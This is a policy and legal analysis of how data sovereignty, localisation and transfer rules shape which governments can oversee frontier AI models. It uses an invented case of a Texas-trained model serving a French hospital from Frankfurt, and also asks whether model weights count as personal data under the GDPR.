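# Data sovereignty rules and where frontier AI can be overseen

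## Parts of an AI system and the grounds for state authority over them

Data sovereignty is the claim that a state's law should govern data produced in its territory or about its people. Governments act on it mainly through localisation laws, which require companies to keep data, or a copy of it, in the country, and transfer restrictions, which let data leave only on stated conditions. The idea has since spread to data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, cites India's data centre policy, which ties domestic data centres to the national interest, and a European Commission plan that treats them as essential for European sovereignty.

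Data sovereignty rules now affect frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies build these models, and the leading ones are in the United States. Governments want to examine the models because a system that helps a programmer find a security flaw can also help an intruder exploit it, and because outsiders find it hard to judge a company's own safety work. Whether a government can examine a model depends on where the model and its records are and whose law binds the people who hold them. The country where the model and records are located is often not the country whose law binds those people.

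### One model in four countries

Suppose that a US company trains a frontier model in Texas. A French hospital uses the model to summarise patient files through a cloud service that another US company runs from a data centre in Frankfurt. Engineers in India maintain the system. An overseer might want access to seven parts of it: the training data, the training run, the weights, the inference servers, the user logs, the safety test records and the staff.

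The training data are the text, images and code from which the model learned. The developer stores its working copies near the chips in Texas, while the originals stay on websites and in archives all over the world. The training run is a long computation on many chips, and an inspector can watch it only while it lasts. Afterwards, the logs, code and saved intermediate versions of the model remain, and the developer may keep them wherever it likes.

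The training run produces the weights, the numbers a model learns. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The weights are a file that can be copied. The developer has the original in Texas, and the Frankfurt data centre needs a copy to answer the hospital. The developer may be unable to access that copy. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers other companies' models through a service called Bedrock, and it places each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. In that arrangement, the operator, meaning the company that runs a data centre or sells cloud services from it, holds that copy of the weights.

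Inference is the running of a trained model to answer a request, and it may happen further away than the customer thinks. AWS's *Regional availability by models* lists three options: a request can stay in a single AWS region such as Frankfurt, move among regions within a wider geography such as the EU, or go to any supported commercial region in the world. From Frankfurt, a customer can choose EU-wide or global routing for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but only global routing for Claude Fable 5.1, although customers in AWS's US regions can keep their Fable 5.1 requests within a fixed geography. A hospital that "uses Frankfurt" may therefore have its patients' files processed on another continent. In the invented case the requests do stay in Frankfurt, so the legal questions are simpler than they often would be.

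User logs, the stored questions and answers, are usually kept where the servers are. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS retains all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and stores it in the region that processed the request. Some eligible customers are exempt until the end of December 2026. AWS does not pass these logs to the developer. But AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that lets AWS share customers' data with a model's developer, and access to certain models requires it. The hospital's logs could therefore be held only by the operator in Germany, or also by the developer in the United States.

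Safety test records hold the results of experiments on what the model can do and how well its safeguards stand up. The developer will hold most of them, but outside testers produce records too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that before the launch of Fable 5, the company worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private organisations, and that together they spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. Knowledge of one model's weak points can therefore be spread across several countries. Staff also know things that nobody wrote down. In the invented case, they include the researchers in the United States, the technicians in Frankfurt and the engineers in India.

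### Making a rule and enforcing it

International law treats a state's power to regulate very differently from its power to enforce. The first is the authority to make rules for conduct, and the second is the authority to inspect, seize or punish. *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020), an entry in the Max Planck encyclopedia of international law, adds the authority of courts to decide disputes and traces the governing principles to the 1927 *Lotus* judgment. A French and a Turkish ship had collided on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals, and a Turkish court wanted to try a Frenchman for it. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a treaty or custom permits it.

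The court was far more permissive about states making rules that cover conduct abroad, and left them "a wide measure of discretion". Kamminga thinks this overstates their freedom, since in practice a state needs a sufficient connection to the conduct. Kamminga considers enforcement abroad clearly unlawful without the host state's consent.

A state can still arrest a person who enters its territory or seize property that lies there, but for the rest it has to ask other states for help, as Ryngaert (2015) explains in *The concept of jurisdiction in international law*. Lawyers have not settled whether the ban on enforcement abroad covers a remote search of a foreign server, which matters for AI because so many parts of a model can be reached over a network. Ryngaert cites a Belgian provision that lets an investigating judge order the copying of data located abroad, provided that the other state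 is informed, and considers searches without that state's consent to be in tension with *Lotus*.

In the hypothetical case, then, France may be entitled to write rules for the Texas developer, but it cannot send inspectors to Texas without US consent.

### Three grounds for a claim

A state's connection to an AI system usually rests on territory, nationality or the market.

Territory is the least contested ground for state authority, and it covers whatever is inside the state's borders. Germany can set security rules for the Frankfurt data centre, regardless of who its owner and customers are.

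The nationality ground gives a state authority over its own citizens and companies, including what they do abroad. Kamminga describes it as older than the modern system of states. On this ground, the United States can forbid the cloud company to serve a particular customer from its Frankfurt site.

The market ground is based on where a product is sold or has its effects. A classic statement of it comes from a 1945 case about the aluminium trade, in which a US court said that a state may impose liabilities for conduct abroad that has consequences within its borders. European authorities at first made little use of the doctrine but have since relied on it in competition cases, including cases against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. The American Law Institute's restatement of the law, which H2O's *Territorial Principle* reproduces, requires the effect to be "substantial". How substantial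 it must be is open to dispute, and Kamminga finds no universal agreement on what the principle contains.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act is the plainest example for AI. The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established, and to foreign providers and deployers of AI systems whose output is used in the EU. The Texas developer therefore comes under the Act when it offers its model to European customers. Training the model does not by itself bring the developer under the Act, because Article 2 excludes research, testing (except in real-world conditions) and development before a model goes on the market or into service. It also excludes systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU has no authority under this article over a model that the developer uses only in its US offices and whose output nobody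 in Europe uses, however capable the model is.

States sometimes invoke other grounds, such as a threat from abroad to their essential interests. Kamminga calls the conditions for that one ill-defined.

### Which state can claim what

In the invented case, the states' claims rest on territory and nationality. EU law applies in both Germany and France, so either country's claim may be made under EU rules.

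| Part | Claims by territory | Claims by nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | United States, over the copies in Texas | United States, through the developer |
| Training run | United States | United States, through the developer |
| Weights | United States over the original, Germany over the Frankfurt copy | United States, through the developer and the operator |
| Inference servers | Germany | United States, through the operator |
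| User logs | Germany, and France over anything the hospital stores itself | United States, through the operator; France, through the hospital |
| Safety test records | United States, and any country where an outside tester keeps results | United States, through the developer; a tester's home state |
| Staff | India over the engineers, Germany and the United States over people working there | India over its citizens; United States, through the employer |

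The market ground attaches to the sale of the model, so it does not divide up in this way. The EU can place duties on the developer as a condition of selling there, including duties that concern records or machines European officials could not physically reach. The hospital has its own duties, since the EU AI Act also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems.

This table does not include every claim to authority. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern inference, uses a scheme from Hawkins and colleagues in which control over computing power depends on territory and on the nationalities of the cloud provider and the chip vendor. If the servers in Frankfurt contain chips from a US vendor, the United States has a further connection to them.

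All of these claims can be valid at once. Ryngaert notes that international law has no rule for ranking lawful claims that overlap. Giving priority to the territorial state would still require someone to decide which state that is, since the model generates its summary in Frankfurt, a doctor reads it in France, and the developer made the choices that shaped it in Texas. Some courts and regulators weigh the interests of the states involved against each other. Ryngaert doubts that judges are well placed to do this and suspects them of favouring their own state.

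### Why a valid claim does not give control

A government with a good legal claim may still be unable to act on it. According to Richardson and colleagues, whether a claim over a data centre leads to control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, meaning the ability to keep the computers, networks and power supply working.

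German police can enter the building in Frankfurt with a court order and carry the servers away, but they might then have a copy of the weights without the encryption keys, the software or the people to run it. US officials have no right to enter the building, but they can give orders to two companies whose managers and assets are in the United States, and those companies can remotely change what happens in Frankfurt.

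On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer. A French hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access that night, as would engineers in India, though no US official had to act abroad.

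The order had a weak legal basis. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called it novel to treat remote access to a model as an export. Doing so contradicted the department's own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill to extend the department's authority to remote access was still before Congress. A customer with employees in Canada went to court to have the order set aside. *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), by Digital Policy Alert, records that the department withdrew the order on 30 June, after it had been in force for more than two weeks.

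### Three aims of oversight

"Oversight" covers at least three aims: learning what a model can do, checking what its developer does, and stopping the model's use. These require access to different parts of the system, so a state may be much better able to achieve one than another.

To learn what a model can do, testers have to give it tasks, preferably before release and with some of its safeguards switched off. They don't need to be near the weights, because a developer can give them access over a network. A French or Indian institute could therefore test the Texas model with no part of it in its own country, if the developer agreed. British testers, for example, worked on Fable 5, an American company's model. Such tests have limits, and two parties can disagree about how dangerous the same behaviour is. None of Fable's testers had found a method that broke through its safeguards across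 the board, but soon after the launch the US government believed it had learned of a way around them. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too.

An overseer checking the developer may want to know whether the company ran the tests it reported, protected the weights from theft, or used as much computing power as it declared. Querying the model will not settle these questions. The evidence is in internal records and staff members' memories, and most of it is in the United States, so other governments depend on US cooperation or on the conditions they can attach to sales. Richardson and colleagues, building on work by Heim and others, suggest that operators could keep records, verify what AI companies say about their use of computing power, and enforce rules against those companies. But an operator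 can vouch only for what happens on its own machines. The cloud company in Frankfurt can report on the hospital's use of the model, but it has no first-hand knowledge of a training run in Texas.

A state can stop a model if it has authority over someone who can switch it off, and it may need very little knowledge to do so. By Anthropic's account, the June letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of the bypass. An order's reach depends on who receives it. Germany could have the Frankfurt servers shut down, and the EU could bar the developer from its market, but in either case the model would keep answering requests from other countries. An order from Washington to the developer reaches furthest because the developer can withdraw the service everywhere, but it works only while the developer and its operators hold all the copies. If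 the developer has published the weights, or a thief has taken them, anyone with a copy and enough chips can keep the model running.

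## Residency, localisation and transfer rules

Other laws already limit where the French hospital's patient files may go, whichever authority wants to examine its use of the Texas model. The term "data sovereignty" covers all of these laws, but their requirements differ considerably. One law may only require a company to keep a copy of its accounts in the country, while another may bar a company from letting a foreign engineer see a patient's name on a screen.

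### What each kind of rule forbids

The least strict arrangement is contractual residency, a supplier's promise to store or process data in a chosen place. If a supplier promises to keep a hospital's files in Frankfurt and then moves them to Ohio, it breaks the contract but may not break any law. The two parties can also change the promise whenever they like.

States impose local-copy duties, which require companies to keep a copy of certain data in the country. *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023), written for the OECD, describes a clear example in the UK's Companies Act 2006. A British company may store its accounting records abroad but must keep a copy in the UK at all times. Officials can then inspect the records in the UK, and the company can do its bookkeeping wherever it likes.

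Transfer restrictions, or conditional transfer rules, allow data to leave the country if certain conditions are met, without requiring a copy to stay there. Many other countries have followed the model of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

The strictest rules require companies to store and process data only in the country. Indonesia's Regulation 71 of 2019 requires certain organisations, chiefly public bodies, to manage, process and store their data in Indonesia. They may store data abroad only if the storage technology is unavailable in Indonesia, under criteria set by a government authority. Some of these laws list specific exceptions. In the Canadian province of New Brunswick, public bodies must ensure that health information is "stored only in Canada and accessed only in Canada", unless, for example, the patient has consented to storage elsewhere.

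| Kind of rule, mildest first | What must stay | What may leave | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual residency | Whatever the contract names | Anything, if both parties agree | A cloud customer's choice of Frankfurt |
| Local copy | One copy | Any further copies | UK accounting records |
| Conditional transfer | Data that fails the conditions | Data that meets them | GDPR |
| Local storage with listed exceptions | The data, and often access to it | Only what the exceptions allow | New Brunswick health records |
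| Local-only processing | Storage and processing | Nothing, or what an authority approves case by case | Indonesia's Regulation 71 |

This ranking is approximate. OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) puts transfer conditions and localisation on two separate scales, because governments use them for different purposes. The scales meet at the strict end, where a complete ban on transfers has the same effect as a requirement to process data locally.

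Some governments have stopped regulating where records are stored and require only access to them. From 2006, Denmark required companies to store their accounts in the country unless they met conditions for keeping them abroad. It dropped this requirement in 2015. A Danish company could then use servers anywhere if it could produce the records in Denmark at any time and kept any necessary passwords there.

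### How data may leave the EU

Chapter V of the GDPR governs transfers but does not define the term. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national data protection regulators, set out a test in its *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). A transfer takes place if the GDPR applies to the sender's processing, the sender discloses the data or otherwise makes it available to a separate organisation, and that organisation is outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

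If the French hospital sends its files to the cloud company's German subsidiary, and nobody outside Europe has access, there is no transfer, even though the parent company is American. The guidelines include a similar case, in which a Danish company uses a supplier with a foreign parent. Under the guidelines, if the supplier obeys a foreign authority's demand for the data, that disclosure is a transfer. The customer must consider this risk before choosing the supplier.

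An exporter needs a legal basis for a transfer. The regulation sets out three, in a fixed order, in the text published as *CHAPTER V* on the site of CNPD, the Luxembourg regulator.

Under Article 45 of the GDPR, the European Commission may issue an adequacy decision, a finding that another country protects personal data well enough. Companies can then send personal data there without specific authorisation. The Commission must consider the country's rule of law, its authorities' access to personal data, and whether it has an independent regulator. It must provide for a review at least every four years, and must repeal, amend or suspend the decision if protection falls short. The EU's Court of Justice can also invalidate a decision, as it did in the *Schrems* cases about the United States.

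Without an adequacy decision, an exporter can provide its own safeguards under Article 46. Usually it signs standard clauses written by the Commission, though a corporate group can also have a regulator approve binding rules for all its members. The people whose data it sends must have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. Because the recipient's government may be able to override the contract, the exporter must also check whether protection will remain essentially equivalent to the EU's, and add further measures if it will not.

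Article 49 covers specific situations in which neither basis is available. It allows a transfer if the person explicitly consents after being warned of the risks, or if a company needs the transfer to perform a contract or defend a legal claim. It also allows transfers for important reasons of public interest, but EU or member state law must recognise the interest. A foreign government's wish to inspect an AI model's logs would not by itself qualify.

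### China, Russia, India and the United States

China combines localisation with transfer conditions through the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and two laws of 2021, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. According to Del Giovane and colleagues, these laws require operators of critical information infrastructure to store in China the personal information and "important data" they collect there. If operators need to send any of it abroad, they first need a security assessment. Important data includes any data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health.

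Whether other companies need an assessment depends on what data they export and how much. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, relaxed its original thresholds in March 2024. Under the 2024 provisions, a company needs an assessment if it exports important data. It also needs one if it has exported ordinary personal information about at least a million people, or sensitive information about at least 10,000, since 1 January of the current year. Exports of sensitive information about fewer people, or of ordinary information about 100,000 to a million people, require a standard contract or a certificate. Exports of ordinary information about fewer than 100,000 people require neither, and some everyday transfers, such as those for hotel bookings and cross-border payments, are exempt at any volume. *Recent Developments in Data Access Policy* (Data Stewards, 2026) lists new measures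 on certification, which took effect in January 2026.

A company that needs an assessment first examines the risks itself and then applies through its provincial regulator. The national regulator considers whether the transfer is necessary, how well the recipient's country protects data and how the export could affect national security. It may also consider any other matter it thinks necessary, so a company can't be sure of the outcome in advance.

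Russia is the usual example of a local-copy rule, although its law now goes somewhat further. Since 2015, Article 18 of the personal data law has required companies that collect Russian citizens' data to record and store it in databases in Russia. An amendment in force since July 2025 also forbids them to record or store the data in foreign databases when they collect it. A company can still send a copy abroad afterwards if it first notifies the regulator and follows the separate transfer rules. The law therefore controls where the first copy is made, and it would forbid a foreign chatbot to write a Russian user's details straight to a server in Texas.

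Unlike the EU, India allows transfers of personal data abroad by default. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 permits transfers to any country that the government has not restricted, but leaves stricter sector-specific laws in place, such as the central bank's requirement to store payment data in India. The rules that the government published in November 2025 add two powers. Under rule 15, the government can set requirements for companies that make personal data available to a foreign state or its agencies. Rule 13 covers "significant data fiduciaries", companies that the government singles out for reasons such as the volume or sensitivity of their data. The government can specify types of personal data that these companies may not send abroad, along with the related traffic data. How strict India's system becomes depends mostly on later orders. As published, the rules bring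 these duties into force after 18 months, in May 2027.

The United States has no general law on data transfers, but in April 2025 the Justice Department brought in a rule aimed at particular adversaries. It covers sales and contracts that would give China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or people and companies tied to them, access to bulk sensitive data about Americans. "Bulk" means genomic data on more than 100 people, health or financial data on more than 10,000, or precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, counted over twelve months. For example, a US company that holds health records on 20,000 Americans may not sell them to a Chinese buyer. It may hire a Chinese contractor to process them only if it meets security requirements written by the US cybersecurity agency. If it sells them to a buyer in Brazil, the contract must forbid resale to the six countries. The rule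 is a transfer restriction rather than a localisation law, because the company may store the records in any country other than those six.

### Three hard cases

Under European law, whether remote access from abroad counts as a transfer depends on whom the person works for. If the engineers in India who maintain the Frankfurt system work for a separate company, including an Indian subsidiary of the cloud operator, the EDPB counts their access as a transfer, even if they only view the data on a screen and never download a file. But an employee of a Polish company who opens its database during a business trip abroad makes no transfer, because an employee is part of the company and not a separate recipient.

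The Chinese regulator's 2022 measures count access from abroad as an outbound transfer, and New Brunswick's law forbids such access unless an exception applies. The UK's accounting rule does not restrict access from abroad, because the copy stays in the country. A contract that promises only "storage in Frankfurt" would not prevent it either.

If a doctor at a French hospital pastes a patient's file into a model that a separate organisation runs in the United States, the hospital has transferred personal data abroad, even if the provider deletes the prompt at once. None of the EDPB's three criteria for a transfer requires the recipient to keep the data, though immediate deletion may well reduce the risk that the hospital has to assess. If the patient enters the same details into the same model from home, there is no transfer, because people who disclose their own data are not exporters. The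 GDPR still applies to the provider if it offers its service to people in the EU.

A local-copy rule would allow the doctor's prompt as long as the original file stayed in France. A local-only rule would forbid it, because the model processes the data abroad even if nothing remains there afterwards. Under the US rule, one prompt would rarely reach the bulk threshold, but a company that sent patient files to a Chinese model all year could exceed it. The threshold applies to the year's total, including data the provider has deleted.

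**A company keeps an encrypted backup abroad and the key at home.** The EDPB's guidelines do not discuss this exact situation. They treat storage in a foreign provider's cloud as a transfer if the three criteria hold, and they make no exception for encryption, so the safer reading is that the backup is a transfer. They also list handing over a password as one way to make data available, and one could argue that a host without the key has received nothing usable. In separate recommendations on safeguards, the EDPB accepts strong encryption with the key held in Europe as effective protection for a backup. The company could therefore make the transfer lawfully, but would still need a basis under Chapter V.

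Elsewhere, the encryption key may make no difference. New Brunswick's law governs where data is stored, so a file held in Ohio counts as stored there even if it is unreadable. The US Justice Department's rule expressly covers encrypted data. Denmark's accounting law took almost the opposite approach, letting records go abroad but requiring the passwords to stay in Denmark.

### Counting the rules

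Counts of localisation measures vary widely because researchers disagree about what to include. Del Giovane and colleagues included only explicit duties to store or process data in the country. Drawing on policy databases and earlier studies, they found 96 measures in 40 countries by early 2023. More than two-thirds were of the strictest type, which requires local storage and bans sending the data abroad. This type made up 91% of the measures in non-OECD countries and 35% in OECD countries.

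An earlier OECD count found 92 data localisation measures in 39 countries by 2021. ITIF (2021), a US think tank that campaigns against such rules, reported 144 in 62 countries, up from 67 measures in 2017. ITIF also counts restrictions that lead companies to keep data in the country without explicitly requiring it.

*Global Trends in Digital Trade Policies and Practices* (Ferracane, González Ugarte and Rogaler, 2025) gives the most recent detailed count. More than a hundred researchers and practitioners, most of them from the countries they studied or closely tied to them, searched for measures and checked them against official gazettes where they could. For 2023, the database covers 146 countries and contains 141 conditional transfer regimes, 106 local-processing requirements, 44 local-storage requirements and 18 duties to use or build data centres in the country. The last three types add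 up to 168 localisation measures. China had the most restrictions across all four types, with 18, followed by Indonesia with 11. Only 15 countries did not regulate transfers.

All these totals are rough guides. As Ferracane and colleagues acknowledge, a simple count weights every measure equally, so a narrow rule about one industry's records counts as much as a rule about everyone's personal data. In the 2023 OECD count, only 14% of localisation measures were aimed at personal data, and many of the others covered business accounts, financial records, public-sector data or telecoms data. An AI developer may therefore face these rules when it tries to sell to a bank or a ministry, even if it has removed every name from its training data.

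### Why governments adopt them, and at what cost

Governments give several reasons for these rules, and a rule that serves one may do little for another. Privacy is the main reason for transfer conditions, because governments want their citizens' data to have the same protection abroad as at home. Regulators, tax inspectors and police want easy access to records, which a local copy provides. National security agencies may want access for themselves or to deny it to a rival, and only the second aim requires the data to be kept exclusively at home. Some governments also believe domestic storage is safer from attack, or hope it will help their own technology companies grow.

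Del Giovane and colleagues note that a government may cite cybersecurity as the reason for a localisation law when it mainly wants to protect local industry. In an OECD and WTO survey, over 70% of businesses either saw no link between localisation and aims such as privacy, security or innovation, or were unsure whether there was one. Businesses bear the cost of these laws, so their scepticism is weak evidence that the laws fail. Cloud companies complained more specifically that localisation makes it harder for them to share the technical data they use to recognise attacks.

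The main economic objection is that companies lose the savings of running one system for many countries, and customers pay more or get fewer services. Businesses in the same survey thought localisation could raise their data management costs by 15% to 55%, depending on the rule. OECD/WTO used survey answers and trade data to model the effects on the world economy. In the model, global GDP would fall by less than 0.1% if every country required local storage but let copies leave. It would fall by 0.5% if every country also banned transfers in finance, telecoms and computer services, and by 4.5% if every country banned all transfers.

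These scenarios are hypothetical, and the report advises readers to pay more attention to how the effects arise than to the exact numbers. In the model, global GDP would fall by nearly 1% if no country regulated data flows, because people and businesses would trust foreign services less. It would rise by about 1.8% if all countries adopted open transfer regimes with safeguards. The economic case is therefore strongest against broad bans and very weak against requirements to keep local copies.

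Restrictions on data flows may leave AI companies with fewer foreign users. Sun and Trefler (2023), cited in the same report, found that adopting AI increased an online service's foreign users tenfold, but that the effect was half as large in countries with strong restrictions.

The US government has told its diplomats to oppose these laws. A State Department cable dated 18 February 2026 and signed by Secretary of State Marco Rubio instructed them to "counter unnecessarily burdensome regulations, such as data localization mandates". Reuters, which saw the cable, described it in *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (CP24, 2026). The department argued that such laws increase costs and cybersecurity risks, limit AI and cloud services and make censorship easier, and it named the GDPR as an example of unnecessary burdens. It also told diplomats to track new proposals and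 promote a rival framework, the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which the United States founded with Canada, Japan and others in 2022.

Geist (2026), in *The Global Battle for Data Control*, describes how the US government used its 2026 report on foreign trade barriers to criticise data sovereignty rules around the world. Geist sees this as half of a strategy. The other half is the CLOUD Act, a US law that asserts access to data wherever it is stored. Other governments can reply that the US restricts transfers too. The Justice Department's rule is narrower than the GDPR, since it names six countries and leaves most other transfers unrestricted, but it rests on a concern many of those governments share about what a foreign state might do with their citizens' data.

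## Whether a trained model counts as regulated data

The rules described so far apply to data, and regulators disagree about whether they also apply to the weights of a model trained on that data. Suppose the operator in Frankfurt sends a copy of the weights to a separate safety institute in India. The GDPR restricts this only if the weights contain personal data, in which case it counts as a transfer and the operator needs a legal basis for it. The EU's transfer rules don't apply to the original delivery from Texas to Frankfurt, because they cover data that leaves Europe.

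The dispute over whether model weights contain personal data is mainly European. Chinese officials could restrict exports of weights as "important data" without settling that question. Governments can also apply export controls to models for reasons unrelated to privacy.

### From text to weights

Before training, a program cuts text into tokens, which are usually longer than a letter and shorter than a word, and gives each one a number. The name "Mia Müller", for example, can become "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training, the model takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers repeat these steps over an enormous amount of text. Error is usually measured as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct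 token. The error is 2.3 if *p* is 0.1 and 0.01 if *p* is 0.99.

The finished file contains billions of numbers, each reflecting many different texts, so it has no entry for Mia Müller that an engineer could look up or delete.

But a model can memorise a passage, meaning that someone can get the model to reproduce it without including the passage in the prompt. If a passage is very distinctive or appears many times in the training data, training can push the probability of each next token close to 1. The model then outputs the whole passage, although the model file contains no ordinary copy of it. Models also learn facts without memorising any one text. For instance, a chatbot can name the head of the Swiss data protection authority, an example given by the Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024).

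In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr and colleagues (2023) measured memorisation in the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers assembled nine terabytes of text from public collections of the kind that developers use. They spent about $200 on queries designed to provoke memorised output, then searched the assembled text for word-for-word matches and found more than 10,000 different memorised passages. In a sample of outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

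The number of memorised passages was probably higher, because the researchers could recognise only text in their own collection. But ordinary users would see such output far less often. The model is also three years old, so the figures are not an estimate for current frontier models.

### What two regulators and a court have decided

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority, concludes that language models do not store personal data. On this view, keeping a model on a server does not count as processing under the GDPR. People cannot demand that a developer correct or delete what a model has learned about them, and a company may use a model even if its developer trained it unlawfully. The GDPR still covers the training, the prompts and the answers. Denmark's authority took a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a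 statistical report. If the two authorities are right, the Frankfurt operator can send the weights to India without needing a legal basis under the transfer rules.

Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board declined to adopt a general rule and said that regulators must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider every means reasonably likely to be used by the developer or anyone else, including people who get hold of the model without permission. Some models automatically fail this test, such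 as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice.

A developer that wants to treat its weights as anonymous has to show, for each of perhaps millions of people, that the person's data is very unlikely to be extracted from the model. Its evidence might include records that it filtered personal data out of the training text or tested the model against known attacks. But the EDPB warns that a successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the developer tried. If the regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

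The nearest ruling from the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB* (2025), arose from the failure of Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments. It pseudonymised the comments by removing the details that identified who wrote them, then gave them to an outside adviser, Deloitte. According to Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* (2025), several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, that nobody had told them that Deloitte would receive their comments.

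The court held that whether pseudonymised data is personal depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. But it assessed the duty to inform people from the SRB's own position when it collected the comments, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). The case fell under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that this regulation defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

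By the same reasoning, one file of weights could be personal data for the developer, who can compare it with the training text, but not for a customer who has no realistic way to extract anything from it. The judgment does not settle whose position counts when the developer sends the file abroad. The safer reading is that the exporter's does, because the exporter has to comply before it sends anything, much as the SRB had to inform people at the outset. An exporter could reply that the transfer rules exist to protect people from what happens at the destination, where a recipient who can't identify anyone poses little danger.

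### Does exporting weights export personal data?

The case for treating an export of weights as a data transfer has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody can recover personal data from the weights.
2. Information that somebody can recover in this way is personal data.
3. Anyone who exports the weights therefore exports personal data.

Hamburg disputes its critics' view that recovering personal information from a model shows that the model contains personal data. A model may produce a true statement about someone by coincidence, and an outsider can rule out coincidence only by checking the output against the training data, which developers rarely publish in full. Hamburg also argues that the learned link between "Mü" and "ller" reflects how German works and contains no information about any particular Mia Müller.

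That is true of two tokens on their own, but a language model predicts each token from all the text before it. After a long and distinctive passage, the most probable next token may well be part of a particular person's phone number. Nasr and colleagues also verified thousands of passages without OpenAI's training data. Even within Germany, the authorities differ in emphasis. The federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), opened a consultation by stating that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

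Recovering personal data from some models does not prove that it can be recovered from all of them. Developers can remove personal details before training, or use differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much the model can learn from any one record. A claim that personal data can be recovered from a model therefore needs evidence about that particular model.

Information that can be recovered from a model may still not be personal data, because under the Court of Justice's case law a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort. Hamburg argues that extraction may fail both tests. The $200 in the ChatGPT experiment paid for queries, not for the researchers' time and expertise or the search through nine terabytes of text. Deliberately overcoming a developer's safeguards might also be illegal in Germany. VISCHER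 takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the means of identification and says lawyers must ask, for each use of a model, whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter a prompt that reveals the data.

Hamburg's objection is stronger for a chatbot than for exported weights. Someone who holds the weights can run as many queries as their computers allow, without the provider's filters or limits. The EDPB therefore tells regulators to consider direct access to the model as well as its answers, and accepts that regulators may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use.

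The objection is weakest when a safety inspector holds the weights. An inspector has the expertise and the computers, may have the developer's permission to attack the model, and may ask for training data to check the results. If the status of the weights depends on who holds them, they are more likely to be personal data when held by an inspector than by an ordinary customer.

One can also accept both premises and deny that exporting weights means exporting personal data. In Hamburg's view, a model creates each answer anew, so any personal data would be created abroad, when somebody enters a prompt. Hamburg rejects the comparison with an encrypted file because a key restores the whole file, whereas nothing can restore the whole training set from the weights. But data protection law does not require complete recovery. A compressed photograph has also permanently lost detail, and it can still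 be personal data. The EDPB also holds that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection.

The argument therefore works only for some models. The EDPB's approach fits the extraction results better than Hamburg's, but a company may not know whether its weights are covered until a regulator has examined them. If weights can be personal data, as the EDPB holds, exporting them to a foreign inspector is harder, but European data protection regulators have their own reason to investigate the model. Under Hamburg's view, the weights can be exported freely, and these regulators have authority only over the training, the prompts and the answers.

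### The proposed new definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the amendment, information would not necessarily be personal just because it could be used to identify someone. Supporters saw this as writing the court's approach into law, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) makes the same argument. The Commission also wanted the power to specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal.

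The EDPB and the EDPS opposed both ideas. In their joint opinion, quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they argued that the Commission should not settle such a question alone, because the answer determines where data protection law applies. The head of the EDPS said the new definition would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

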